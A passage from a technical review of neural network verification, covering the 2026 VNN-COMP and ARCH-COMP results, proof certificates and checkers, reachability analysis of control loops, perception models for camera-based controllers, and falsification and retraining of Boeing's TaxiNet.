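Rounding also complicates judging at VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition. Earlier rounds accepted a counterexample even if it missed the specification's limits by a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. Suppose that the network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) takes inputs between −1 and 1, and that outputs above 1.00005 are forbidden. The output never exceeds 1, so a tool that reports the network as safe is right. With a tolerance of 0.0001, however, the referees would also have to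 accept x = 1 as a counterexample, because its output of 1 is only 0.00005 short of the forbidden range.

Ladner and colleagues changed the rule for 2026. The input must now lie exactly inside the permitted region. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software, and what happens next depends on the output:

- If the output is exactly within the forbidden range, the tool gets full points, and any tool that returned a proof for the same instance is wrong.
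- If the output misses the forbidden range by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its answer does not count against a proof.

Both tools in the example would therefore still earn points, but the near miss would no longer be evidence that the property is false. Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise. The reference run also rounds numbers, so a borderline counterexample could pass on one machine and fail on another.

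### Errors in the 2026 competition

The organisers counted each tool's wrong answers on the regular benchmarks, together with its claims of a violation that came without a valid counterexample.

| Tool | Wrong or unsupported answers | Instances settled |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 559 |
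| CORA | 1 | 1,776 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 |

The other five tools, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, are not in the list. Agate's developer, David Shriver, traced its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that prepares them for output. Agate's search may have worked, but the organisers could not tell.

A low error count is only weak evidence that a tool's proofs are sound, because a false proof normally comes to light only if another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox, for example, runs the network on many sample inputs, searches near the most promising ones for more extreme outputs, and reports a proof if it finds no forbidden output. Its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound", since a violation could lie between the samples. The organisers nevertheless credited SobolBox with 204 proofs and counted only two errors. Most of those properties may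 well be true, though SobolBox has not proved them.

The α,β-CROWN team built counterexamples into some of the 60 instances in SoundnessBench and made them hard for standard search methods to find. Any proof a tool returns for one of these instances is wrong, even if no competing tool finds the counterexample. The benchmark based on 3-SAT puzzles serves a similar purpose, because its designer knows that 50 of the 100 puzzles have a solution and 50 do not. Ladner and colleagues plan to explore using such known answers in the scoring.

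Developers can also test their own tools. ACT, for example, runs the network on sample inputs and compares the outputs with the bounds it has calculated. Any output outside the bounds reveals a bug, but finding none does not prove that the bounds are correct.

### Vibecheck

Vibecheck, the runner-up, raises the question of how much it matters who or what wrote a verifier's code. Its developers call it "vibe-coded", meaning they described what they wanted and an AI system, mostly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the program. Vibecheck combines several known ways of bounding a network's output with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors, which the developers think may be new.

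The organisers could check each of Vibecheck's counterexamples by running the network on it, so accepting them doesn't require trusting Vibecheck's code. Confidence in its proofs rests on a program that an AI wrote in two months, and on the other tools having found no valid counterexamples to them. α,β-CROWN builds on a long series of published methods, but accepting its proofs also requires trusting its code. If both tools returned proofs that an independent program could check, nobody would need to trust either tool's code, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

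### How to prove that no counterexample exists

Such proofs are based on Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities. Take these two:

2x − y ≤ 1  
−6x + 3y ≤ −6

Multiplying the first inequality by 3 and adding the second cancels both variables and leaves 0 ≤ −3. This is impossible, so no x and y satisfy both inequalities. The multipliers 3 and 1 are the whole proof, and anyone can check them with arithmetic, no matter how the solver found them. Farkas' lemma guarantees that non-negative multipliers producing such a contradiction exist whenever a finite list of linear inequalities has no solution. A linear-programming solver can construct them as it runs.

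The lemma applies to a ReLU network once the verifier has fixed every ReLU as on or off. The proof is therefore a tree, with a split at each branching point and a list of multipliers at the end of each branch. For the network f, with x between −1 and 1 and outputs above 1.2 forbidden, one split is enough:

- **The first ReLU is on.** Then x ≥ 0, so the input to the second ReLU, −x, is at most 0 and its output is 0. This leaves f(x) = x. A forbidden output requires −x < −1.2, while the region requires x ≤ 1. Adding the two gives 0 < −0.2.
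- **The first ReLU is off.** Then x ≤ 0 and f(x) = −x. A forbidden output requires x < −1.2, while the region requires −x ≤ 1. The sum is again 0 < −0.2.

Both multipliers are 1 in each case. The step that switches off the second ReLU is a *lemma*, an intermediate fact that avoids a further split. Each lemma in a proof needs its own justification.

A program checks the proof by going through the tree, confirming that each split covers both states of a ReLU, and adding up the inequalities at the end of each branch. The check needs no division, which helps keep rounding errors small. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* added this method to Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. If a rounding error leads Marabou to a false conclusion, the sums do not produce a contradiction and the user gets a warning.

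### Who checks the checker

Marabou's first proof checker was part of Marabou itself and was written in C++ with floating-point arithmetic, so it could make the same kind of error it was meant to catch. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) explains why researchers concentrated on making the checker more reliable rather than the verifier. A mature verifier is a complex library that runs on several platforms, and proving it correct would be close to infeasible, while a checker can be far smaller.

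Researchers therefore rewrote the checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. It calculates with exact numbers and lets users run a program and prove it correct in the same language. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes an early stage, when the team had shown only that the checker complied with certain theorems of linear algebra. By 2025, Komendantskaya could report the first certified proof checker for neural network verification.

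The extra reliability limits the size of the networks these methods can handle, because exact arithmetic is slow and the certified checker doesn't support some basic optimisations that verifiers use. Rocq-NN-Roll, a 2026 project, is more ambitious and proves an entire verifier correct, but it can only handle networks with a few neurons.

### Smaller proofs in a standard format

Proofs can also be too big to store. For the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, Marabou's proofs averaged about 302,000 lists of multipliers. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, found that most were unnecessary, because Marabou records every lemma it derives, even if the proof never uses it.

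Their method works backwards from each contradiction and keeps only the lemmas that the contradiction depends on. It then looks for contradictions that would still hold with looser limits. In the example with the multipliers 3 and 1, suppose that a lemma had tightened the limit in the first inequality from 1.5 to 1. The original limit would give 0 ≤ −1.5, which is still impossible, so the proof doesn't need the lemma.

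On six benchmarks, the best version of the method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. The savings also allowed Marabou to finish more proofs. With 16 gigabytes of memory, the original version ran out of memory on 57 of 180 ACAS Xu queries and proved 82 properties. Deleting unused lemmas, without the search for spare room, eliminated the memory failures and raised the number of proofs to 107, although 29 queries ran out of time.

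Verifiers' proofs are also hard to check with a different program because each verifier has had its own proof format. In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) combined Marabou with a leading logic solver. The resulting tool writes its proofs in Alethe, a format that other logic solvers already use, and an independent program, Carcara, checks them. Nobody has formally verified Carcara, but it uses exact arithmetic and has much less code than PICID.

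PICID also uses the proofs to speed up its search. When a branch ends in a contradiction, the proof shows which splits caused it, and the tool can skip other branches that contain the same combination of splits. When no counterexample existed, PICID was on average 2.3 to 5 times as fast as a version of Marabou that wrote proofs in the same format.

Isac and colleagues tested PICID on four benchmarks and report that more than 99% of its proofs were valid. This figure includes only the proofs that Carcara finished checking. The parallel version of PICID answered "no counterexample" 598 times. It produced no proof for 54 of these answers because it had settled them in a preparatory stage that the proofs don't cover. Carcara ran out of time or memory on another 12. Of the remaining 532 proofs, 527 were valid, three contained steps that PICID had marked as unproven, and two were invalid. Valid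 proofs therefore backed 88% of the 598 answers.

Four of the five faulty proofs came from one small benchmark, cersyve, where only six of ten proofs were valid. Its networks are safety certificates for control systems, so a false proof could do real harm. Marabou had found a counterexample to one of PICID's cersyve answers, so that answer was wrong. Its proof had gaps at the steps where the error may have occurred, so a user would have known not to rely on it.

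Carcara checks proofs against a real-number description of the network, so a valid proof removes doubt about rounding in the verifier but not about rounding in the deployed network.

### Fast verifiers without proofs

The top three tools in the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, all ran on graphics processors. In 2025, Cordeiro and colleagues listed α,β-CROWN as a tool without proof certificates, and the developers' descriptions for the 2026 competition do not mention certificates for any of the three. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for floating-point rounding only when it runs on an ordinary processor.

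NeuralSAT, in fourth place, can produce proofs, but they omit many details, which its checker has to fill in by repeatedly calling an optimisation solver that uses floating-point arithmetic. PICID's developers compared the two tools on ACAS Xu. NeuralSAT ruled out a counterexample for 135 queries, in an average of 76 seconds, while the parallel version of PICID did so for 110, in an average of 618 seconds. But NeuralSAT had only 58 confirmed proofs, compared with 98 for PICID.

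The leading tools get much of their speed from linear bounds on many layers at once, but Isac and colleagues left such methods out of PICID because proofs for them are inherently complex. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose a way to produce proofs for a related shortcut, in which the verifier merges similar neurons and analyses a smaller network. One part of the proof shows that the property holds for the smaller network, and the other shows that the smaller network allows every output of the original. They have not yet evaluated the method in experiments.

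Researchers can also check a bounding rule once, such as the straight line used as an upper limit for a ReLU, instead of checking each result. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) presents ProveSound, which uses a logic solver to prove such rules or find errors in them. It works on a symbolic network that represents the relevant part of any real one, so the result holds for any number of layers. ProveSound replaces proofs that experts used to write by hand, but it checks only the mathematics, so a verifier can still have a bug in the code that applies a correct rule.

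Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. If proofs had been mandatory in 2026, the three leading tools would have earned points only for their counterexamples, based on their developers' descriptions.

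## Proofs about a network controlling a physical system

To prove that the braking car stops in time, a verifier has to follow the network and the car through many rounds of the control loop. Proving that the controller brakes fully within 50 metres of an obstacle is not enough. The usual method, *reachability analysis*, starts from a set of states and computes an enclosure, a region that is certain to contain every state the loop can reach from them. If the enclosure contains no unsafe states, the modelled system is safe from every starting state in the set.

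### Following a set around the loop

The calculation repeats the same steps for every control period:

1. Bound the network's output over the current set of states, with the techniques used for a network on its own.
2. Push the set through the equations of motion, allowing every command within those bounds. The result encloses all the states the machine can pass through before the next command.
3. Compare this enclosure with the unsafe states. If they overlap, stop without a proof. Otherwise return to step 1 with the states at the end of the period.

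*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes a version for machines that move continuously. The command stays constant between updates, so the tool treats it as an extra state variable whose rate of change is zero. A standard method for differential equations can then handle the state and the command together.

The machine may still be safe if there is an overlap in step 3, because the enclosure usually contains states that the loop cannot reach. A proof normally covers a fixed stretch of time, called the horizon. But sometimes a new set lies entirely inside the previous one, so the loop can never leave that set and the proof holds for all time.

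### Why the enclosure grows

Suppose the state is a single number x, the controller outputs u = −0.5x, and the next state is x + u, so each step halves x. If x starts in [1, 2], it lies in [0.5, 1] after one step and in [0.25, 0.5] after two.

A tool that keeps only the bounds on x and u computes a wider range. Over [1, 2], u lies between −1 and −0.5. Because the tool doesn't record which x produced which u, it must allow for x = 1 with u = −1, and x = 2 with u = −0.5. Its enclosure is therefore [0, 1.5] after one step and [−0.75, 1.5] after two. The true range halves in width at every step while the computed one grows by half, so after ten steps the widths are about 0.001 and 58. If negative values are unsafe, the proof fails at the second step, although x is still at least 0.25 at that point.

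The same error arose when interval arithmetic treated the two ReLUs in the absolute-value network as independent. In a closed loop, the error from one step carries over into the next.

The remedy is to write x and u in terms of a shared symbol. Let x = 1.5 + 0.5e, where e can be anything from −1 to 1. Then u = −0.75 − 0.25e, and

x + u = 0.75 + 0.25e,

which is exactly the range [0.5, 1]. A *zonotope* does this for many variables at once, writing each as a constant plus multiples of shared symbols. A ReLU that could be on or off needs an approximation. If its input z lies between −1 and 1, its output always lies within 0.25 of 0.5z + 0.25, so the tool uses that line and adds a new symbol for the gap. This costs some accuracy, but the output keeps its link to e.

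*Star sets* also place linear constraints on the symbols. They can represent a ReLU exactly, using one star for when it is on and another for when it is off, but the number of stars can double with every ReLU that could be either. *Taylor models* suit curved motion. They describe each variable as a polynomial in the starting values plus a small interval that bounds the polynomial's error. For angles up to half a radian, for example, θ − θ³/6 differs from sin θ by less than 0.0003.

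### What no algorithm can decide

Better set representations cannot remove every "unknown". No algorithm can settle all reachability questions for linear hybrid systems, even without a network. In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) proved that the problem is also undecidable for a network controlling a machine that only returns the network's output to it as the next state.

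The proof uses the network to run a program with two counters. Each instruction adds one to a counter, subtracts one, or jumps to another line if a counter is zero. Such programs can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can decide for all of them whether they ever stop. The network receives the line number and the two counters, executes one instruction, and outputs the new values, which the loop returns as its next inputs. It needs only three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers. An algorithm that could always decide whether the loop reaches the "stop" line could also decide whether any program stops, which is impossible. Without the loop, the same question about a ReLU network is NP-complete, which is hard but solvable.

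A search can still find failures. For systems whose motion follows linear rules, possibly with switches between them, a program can compute exactly which states are reachable after one step, then two, and so on. Schilling and Zimmermann show that this search ends if an unsafe state is reachable but may run forever if the system is safe. Practical tools avoid this by searching only up to a fixed horizon, overestimating the set of reachable states, and sometimes returning no verdict.

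### The 2026 competition for closed loops

ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition, has a category for neural networks that control physical systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the category's eighth round, in which four tools ran on the same hardware. CORA uses zonotopes extended with polynomial terms. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds from α,β-CROWN with Taylor models of the physical system, and JuliaReach combines zonotopes for the network with Taylor models. immrax uses intervals and polytopes.

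The organisers do not rank the tools. The table lists the 12 benchmarks, with the number of times the controller acts within the horizon.

| Benchmark | State variables | Horizon | Control steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 50 | All four tools proved it |
| TORA (cart with a rotating weight), three controllers | 4 | 20 s or 5 s | 20 or 10 | Three tools proved all three; immrax proved two |
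| Unicycle | 4 | 10 s | 50 | Three tools proved it |
| VerticalCAS (aircraft collision avoidance) | 4 | 10 s | 10 | Tools proved 3 of 8 cases and refuted 5 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | 20 | Three tools proved it; immrax refuted a variant |
| Double pendulum, two controllers | 4 | 1 s or 0.4 s | 20 | Two tools proved one; three refuted the other |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | 20 | Three tools refuted it |
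| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s | 30 | Three tools proved it; immrax's result is unclear |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 50 | Two tools proved it |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | 40 | No tool settled it |
| Navigation, two controllers | 4 | 6 s | 30 | Four tools proved one; two proved the other |
| CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 4 | 10 s | 500 | CORA proved it for a smaller starting set |

The number of state variables does not reliably predict how hard a proof will be. CORA proved the 12-variable quadrotor benchmark in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach needed 58 minutes and split the starting set into 1,024 pieces, while JuliaReach succeeded only after shrinking each starting range to a hundredth of its width. CartPole has only four variables but runs for 500 control steps, and each step can add error. CORA's CartPole proof covers 40% of the starting range in each dimension, less than 3% of the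 original volume.

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the docking failure to the benchmark's nonlinear requirement, a speed limit that rises with the distance between the two spacecraft. The benchmark also leaves almost no margin. In the worst corner of the starting set, the spacecraft moves at 0.396 metres per second and the limit is 0.403, so even a small error in the enclosure makes the proof fail. JuliaReach did find a proof when the range of starting velocities was halved.

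Training can greatly affect how long a proof takes. The two navigation controllers have the same architecture, but the designers trained one on sets of states instead of single points. CORA proved that controller safe in 2.3 seconds and needed 412 seconds for the other.

Some verdicts depend on details of the model. In the benchmarks, the controller reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its command in between, but immrax models it as reacting continuously. The single pendulum fails to reach its target range in time with continuous feedback, as a simulation confirms, but the other three tools proved that it succeeds with updates every 0.05 seconds. For attitude control, the report's table lists immrax's result as a refutation, but the text describes it as a proof.

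The tools also simplified VerticalCAS. After most advisories, the pilot may choose among several accelerations, and the requirement covers every choice. The tools instead fixed the choice to either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closer together, so each proof covers only one way of responding.

All these networks are small, with at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, whereas the competition for isolated networks includes one with 138 million parameters. The four tools settled essentially the same benchmark instances as in 2025, although JuliaReach became much faster, cutting its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

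### A learned substitute for the camera

None of the 12 benchmarks involves a camera. The controllers receive the state as numbers, so the equations describe the whole loop. For a network that steers by camera, step 1 would require the set of all images the camera could record from a given position. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, note that no established way exists to define this set mathematically.

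One answer is to train a second network to produce the images. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) describes this approach for the small version of TaxiNet, the taxiing system whose input is an image of 8 × 16 grey pixels. (Guy Katz, who led the work on Reluplex, is a different researcher.) The team collected 10,000 simulated images from one 200-metre stretch of runway and trained a generator to imitate them. The generator's inputs are the plane's offset, its heading, and two numbers that represent other variation, such as whether a centre-line dash is in view. Joining the generator to the steering network gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels.

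The team divided the offsets and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they computed the smallest and largest steering commands and marked every cell that the plane could reach next. The analysis proved that the plane stays within 10 metres of the centre line from any starting offset on the runway if its heading error is reasonably small. If the plane starts within 10 degrees of straight ahead, it reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

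This method loses the link between state and command, just as the interval calculation for x did. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, call the resulting error "one-step error". Rounding each new set up to whole cells adds a "multi-step error". They reduced the one-step error with star sets, and the multi-step error by joining two rounds of the loop into one larger network before rounding. On the taxiing problem, the region in which the plane finally settles shrank from 661 cells to 383 with star sets, and to 240 with both changes. Their first attempt, with α,β-CROWN, failed because its initial bounds on the steering angle were so loose that the tangent in the equations of motion had no finite bound.

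Rounding was a bigger problem in Cai and colleagues' version of the braking car, which has 10,000 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second. A car in the slowest row moves at most 1.5 centimetres in one control period. But some cars in the cell cross into the next one, so the tool marks that whole cell as reachable, then the one after it, until the enclosure reaches the obstacle. When they analysed one period at a time, they could prove no cell safe for a convolutional controller, even for an almost stationary car far from the obstacle. When they analysed three periods together, they proved 2,669 cells safe. Simulations found failures in another 3,463, and the remaining 3,868 were undecided.

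Updating the controller less often made the proofs easier, because the car moved further between roundings. At 5 updates per second instead of 20, only 3.5% of the cells remained undecided. But the slower controller was also slightly less safe, with 4.4% more unsafe cells found in simulations.

All these proofs hold only for images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues therefore measured the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator could produce. This exposed a poor generator that had learned only the gaps between the centre-line dashes. The measurement cannot show whether a generator covers rain, night or another runway, because the training images included none of them. The team also excluded the extreme values of the two extra inputs because they often produced distorted images.

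### A table of the network's errors

Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the large TaxiNet network and its camera with a table of error rates, which avoids generating images. They used this table with PRISM, a program that calculates probabilities in finite models, to find the chance that the plane leaves the taxiway or turns too far.

In the model, two estimation errors in a row can cause a failure within the first two steps. The plane starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. With probability 0.27, the network misjudges the plane's position or heading and the controller orders an unnecessary right turn. The plane is then to the right of the line and pointing right. With probability 0.037, the next estimate causes another right turn, which takes the plane past the 35-degree limit. The probability of failure within two steps is therefore about 1%.

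The multiplication relies on the pictures being independent, but a shadow that causes the network to make an error on one picture may well cause an error on the next.

The table's probabilities are also estimates from a finite sample. For example, in 398 pictures from the far left of the taxiway, the network never placed the plane on the right, so the model gives this error a probability of zero, though at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 0.75%. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed confidence intervals for the final result, but left out errors that never occurred in the data. Calculating the intervals was possible for only four steps within two hours, whereas PRISM handled 30 steps without them in less than a tenth of a second.

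*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) builds sampling error into the perception model. It combines confidence intervals with a smooth curve for the detection rate as a function of the state. If the models of the controller and the motion are also conservative, the verification result is conservative with high probability. The paper demonstrates the method on emergency braking in the CARLA driving simulator. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) adds a separate check of whether a guarantee derived from one set of data still holds in deployment.

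### Assumptions derived from the requirement

Engineers can also leave the camera and network out of the proof and work out what the rest of the system needs from them. This is *assume-guarantee* reasoning, which Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, proposed for systems with neural networks. For the taxiing plane, the argument has two premises:

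- The controller and plane meet the requirement whenever the position estimates satisfy an assumption A.
- The camera and network always produce estimates that satisfy A.

If both are true, the whole system meets the requirement. Such a division of duties between components is called a contract. Zheng and colleagues recommend contracts for neural perception that cover, for example, sensor quality, delays and permitted errors. They stress that writing a contract does not guarantee that the component fulfils it.

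The difficulty is finding A. The algorithm that Păsăreanu and colleagues used for TaxiNet first marks the failures in their finite model of the controller and the plane's motion. It then works backwards and marks every situation that leads to failure no matter what the network reports next. The result is a small automaton that specifies, after any sequence of estimates, which estimates are still acceptable. They proved that this is the weakest possible assumption, meaning that the model is safe with a given network exactly when that network satisfies it.

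This automaton refers to the plane's true position, which may be unknown in operation, so they also built a version that uses only the estimates. This version has seven states when the offset and heading are each divided into three bands. At first the plane is on the line and points straight ahead, and every estimate is acceptable. A wrong estimate does no harm if it makes the controller go straight. If an estimate causes a right turn, the plane ends up to the right of the line and pointing right. From there, going straight would take it off the taxiway and turning right would exceed the angle limit, so the next estimate must cause a left turn. After that turn, the plane is parallel to the line, and the controller may go straight or turn left again.

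The automaton does not need the true position because the model contains no disturbances. The estimates determine the commands, which determine where the plane goes from its known starting point. The automaton has exactly one state for each of the seven combinations of offset and heading that the plane can reach. A gust of wind or a skid could put a real plane somewhere else, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

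The method scales well to finer divisions of the offset. With 101 bands, the network has 303 possible outputs and the model has 92,709 states, but the automaton has only 301 states. A laptop computed the automaton in 82 seconds.

Păsăreanu and colleagues then added the automaton to a PRISM model as a monitor that stops the system at the first unacceptable estimate. They used PRISM to confirm that the plane in the model never broke either safety requirement. However, the probability of a stop approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for the more accurate of two networks. With the error rates published for the three-band model, the chance of a stop by the second estimate is already about 8%, so a plane with this network would rarely finish a long taxi.

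The automaton that includes true positions also gives rules for single pictures, such as rules that tolerate one misjudged band but not two. A network that satisfies all the rules also satisfies the assumption, so they are sufficient for safety, though stricter than necessary. Engineers can test them on individual labelled pictures without a whole run, and the team's industrial partner uses them to help write requirements for the network. But passing these tests shows only that the network satisfies the rules on the pictures tested, so the second premise remains unproved.

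## Failures found by simulation, and retraining on them

Nobody has proved that a real camera and its network always produce good enough estimates, so engineers also search for runs in which they don't. This search is called falsification. It only requires running a simulator, so it works even with commercial flight and driving simulators that are far too complicated for a verifier to analyze.

### Scoring a run

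A bare "pass" or "fail" gives a search little to work with. If 1,000 runs pass, the verdicts don't show which of them came closest to failing. Falsification tools therefore write the specification in a temporal logic that also gives every run a number, its *robustness*. (This is unrelated to the local robustness of an image classifier.) Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, set out the usual rules for one such language, signal temporal logic:

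- A simple condition such as "the gap is at least 5 metres" scores its margin, here the gap minus 5.
- "Not A" scores the negative of A's score.
- "A and B" scores the lower of the two scores, and "A or B" the higher.
- "Always A" scores the lowest value that A takes in the time window, and "eventually A" the highest.

A negative score means that the run violates the formula. Suppose the formula requires the gap between the braking car and the obstacle to always be at least 5 metres. A run with gaps of 12, 8 and 4.5 metres has margins of 7, 3 and −0.5, and its score is the smallest of these, −0.5. A run with gaps of 12, 8 and 5.2 metres passes with a score of 0.2, and a search should probably look for failures near it.

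The rules also handle nested formulas. For example, the relaxed TaxiNet requirement is that the plane must come within 1.5 metres of the centre line in the first 10 seconds and then stay that close. For each moment in those 10 seconds, the tool finds the smallest margin from then on, and the score is the largest of these values. A plane that starts 6 metres off the line but stays within 0.9 metres of it after the eighth second scores at least 0.6.

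Sometimes the score gives the search no direction. For example, when a requirement concerns the gear a car is in, the score stays constant until the gear changes. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with 19 formalised driving rules, addresses a similar plateau. It scores a car that leaves the road by the area of the car outside the permitted zone. This area stops growing once the whole car is outside, so the score also includes a term for the car's distance from the zone. For keeping clear of other vehicles, the benchmark offers two scores, the worst single violation and the sum of all violations. If a driver often comes slightly too close, the worst violation is small but the sum is large.

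Rules can also conflict. Chang and colleagues describe a Waymo car that swerved almost into oncoming traffic to avoid a scooter rider who had fallen onto the road. Their benchmark therefore ranks the rules and gives each a weight of 2ᵐ, where m is the number of rules below it. With these weights, breaking one rule always outweighs breaking all the lower-ranked rules combined.

### Driving the score down

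Scoring every run turns falsification into a minimisation problem. The tool searches for the starting state and inputs with the lowest score, and it can stop as soon as it finds a negative one. It usually can't calculate which change will lower the score, because the simulator is a black box and the score isn't smooth, so it learns from earlier runs. The *cross-entropy method* runs a batch of random situations, keeps the lowest-scoring ones and draws the next batch from a distribution concentrated around them. *Bayesian optimisation* fits a statistical model to the scores and uses it to pick the next situation.

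Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues illustrate the search with a simulated car with an automatic gearbox, whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. The search sets the throttle at seven moments and the brake at three. With full throttle at the first three moments and none afterwards, the speed peaks at 119.6 in that time, which scores 0.4. Full throttle throughout takes the speed to 120.2, which scores −0.2 and is a counterexample. In ten attempts with up to 1,500 simulations each, random sampling never found a counterexample. FReaK, a tool that fits a simpler model to the runs so far and calculates the worst input for that model, found one after 4.8 simulations on average.

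The team then used a language model, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, for the search. The prompt contained the formula, the names of the inputs and outputs, and the results of earlier runs. In all ten attempts, the model found inputs that broke the speed limit on the first simulation, presumably because the words "throttle" and "speed" reveal the answer. A smaller model given only numbered inputs and scores needed 25.2 simulations on average and failed once.

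On 21 requirements from the 2025 falsification competition, gpt-5-mini came first or tied for first on 14, although it was limited to 100 simulations per attempt and the other tools were allowed 1,500. It was much weaker on others, including a requirement on a neural network controller for which it succeeded in one attempt out of ten, while random sampling succeeded every time, after 39 simulations on average.

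### Searching scenes instead of pixels

When the system has a camera, it is usually better to search over features of the scene, such as the weather, the time of day and the positions of the vehicles, than over pixels. Most ways of changing the pixels give a picture that no camera would record. Researchers call the space of scene features a *semantic feature space*. It may have only half a dozen dimensions, and every point in it is a scene that could plausibly occur. The simulator has a record of where it placed each object, so nobody has to label the pictures by hand. A person can also read the failures and look for a common cause, which is hard to do with altered pixels.

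The search can find only failures that the chosen features can produce. If the weather settings don't include fog, the search can't show how the system copes with it.

Scenic is a programming language for describing such scenes. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes. *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Seshia, Torfah and colleagues, 2021) introduces the language with the example of a badly parked car. The program puts a car near the kerb and turns it left or right by a random angle, and the sampler chooses everything else. Extra lines can require, for example, that another car be within 5 metres of a taxi. Later versions of the language also describe behaviour over time. In one program by Chang and colleagues, a car drives straight across a randomly chosen four-way intersection and brakes when anything comes within a safety distance, which the search can set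 between 10 and 20 metres.

VerifAI, a toolkit from the University of California, Berkeley, connects a Scenic program to a simulator and a specification. It repeats four steps:

1. A sampler picks values for the features.
2. The simulator runs the system in the resulting scene.
3. A monitor computes the score of the run.
4. The toolkit records the features and the score in a table, and the sampler may use the score to choose the next scene.

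Some samplers ignore the scores and spread their samples over the space, while others, such as the cross-entropy method, concentrate on low-scoring regions. The table of failures can also supply new training data for the network, as *VERIFAI* (2019) describes.

Retraining isn't always the right repair. In one demonstration by Seshia and colleagues, a car had to change lanes before it reached a broken-down vehicle. The failures revealed that the perception network had estimated a distance of 30 metres as 14.5, and that the car had travelled more slowly than the controller's design assumed. Retraining on new images might fix the network, but the controller needed a new design.

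### What the search found in TaxiNet

The most complete example is the TaxiNet study by Fremont and colleagues. Boeing gave the Berkeley researchers a network without telling them which images it was trained on, so they couldn't guess its weak spots. They connected VerifAI to the flight simulator X-Plane and wrote a Scenic program describing the conditions in which the plane should work.

The time of day ranged from 6 am to 6 pm, and there were six types of cloud. Two-thirds of the runs had no rain. The plane started up to 8 metres to either side of the centre line, up to 2,000 metres along the runway and up to 30 degrees off course. It could reach the line in time from any of these positions. To pass, the plane had to meet the relaxed requirement.

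In more than 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met this requirement only 55.2% of the time. In 9.1% of the runs, the plane left the runway entirely. The researchers plotted the scores against each feature and found several kinds of failure:

- In the early morning, when the light was dim, the plane consistently failed to follow the line.
- Between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along the runway, it veered off completely. Another runway crosses there, and the markings disappear.
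- On clear afternoons, its performance went up and down from one hour to the next.
- Starting at a steep angle or far from the line also led to failures.

The fluctuations on clear afternoons were puzzling because the runway was bright and TaxiNet did very well at noon. The researchers compared images from different times and noticed that the plane's own shadow enters the camera's view shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Clouds make the shadow much fainter. To test whether the shadow was the cause, they ran the same afternoons in X-Plane with shadows switched off, and the fluctuations disappeared.

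They also repeated the failing runs using the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. The plane then met the requirement every time, so the network, not the steering controller, had caused all the failures.

The shadow was not among the six features, but the search could find it because X-Plane draws shadows that depend on the time of day and the clouds. A simulator with simpler lighting would not have shown this fault.

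### Retraining TaxiNet

Fremont and colleagues then trained new networks on simulated images, using training sets the same size as Boeing's. They tested each network on runs from the original scenario.

| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes from the Scenic program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Scenes spread evenly over the feature space | 83% | 0.6% |
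| Scenes concentrated on the start of the runway and the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the rise from 55% to 86% came from variety in the training scenes. Retraining on random scenes from the whole scenario, with no preference for failures, raised the figure to 82% and removed the dependence on the time of day and the clouds.

Concentrating training on the hard parts of the runway added only a few points. The specialised network did better at the intersection, although the plane still typically strayed several metres from the line there. On the rest of the runway, the specialised network did worse than the two networks trained on general scenes.

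A further experiment shows this trade-off more clearly. The team continued training the network that scored 82%, adding 20% more images. Extra general scenes raised the score to 85%. Scenes that the cross-entropy method had selected as likely failures left it at 82%, and scenes from the intersection alone lowered it to 73%. A test of the last network only at the intersection might have missed its worse performance elsewhere.

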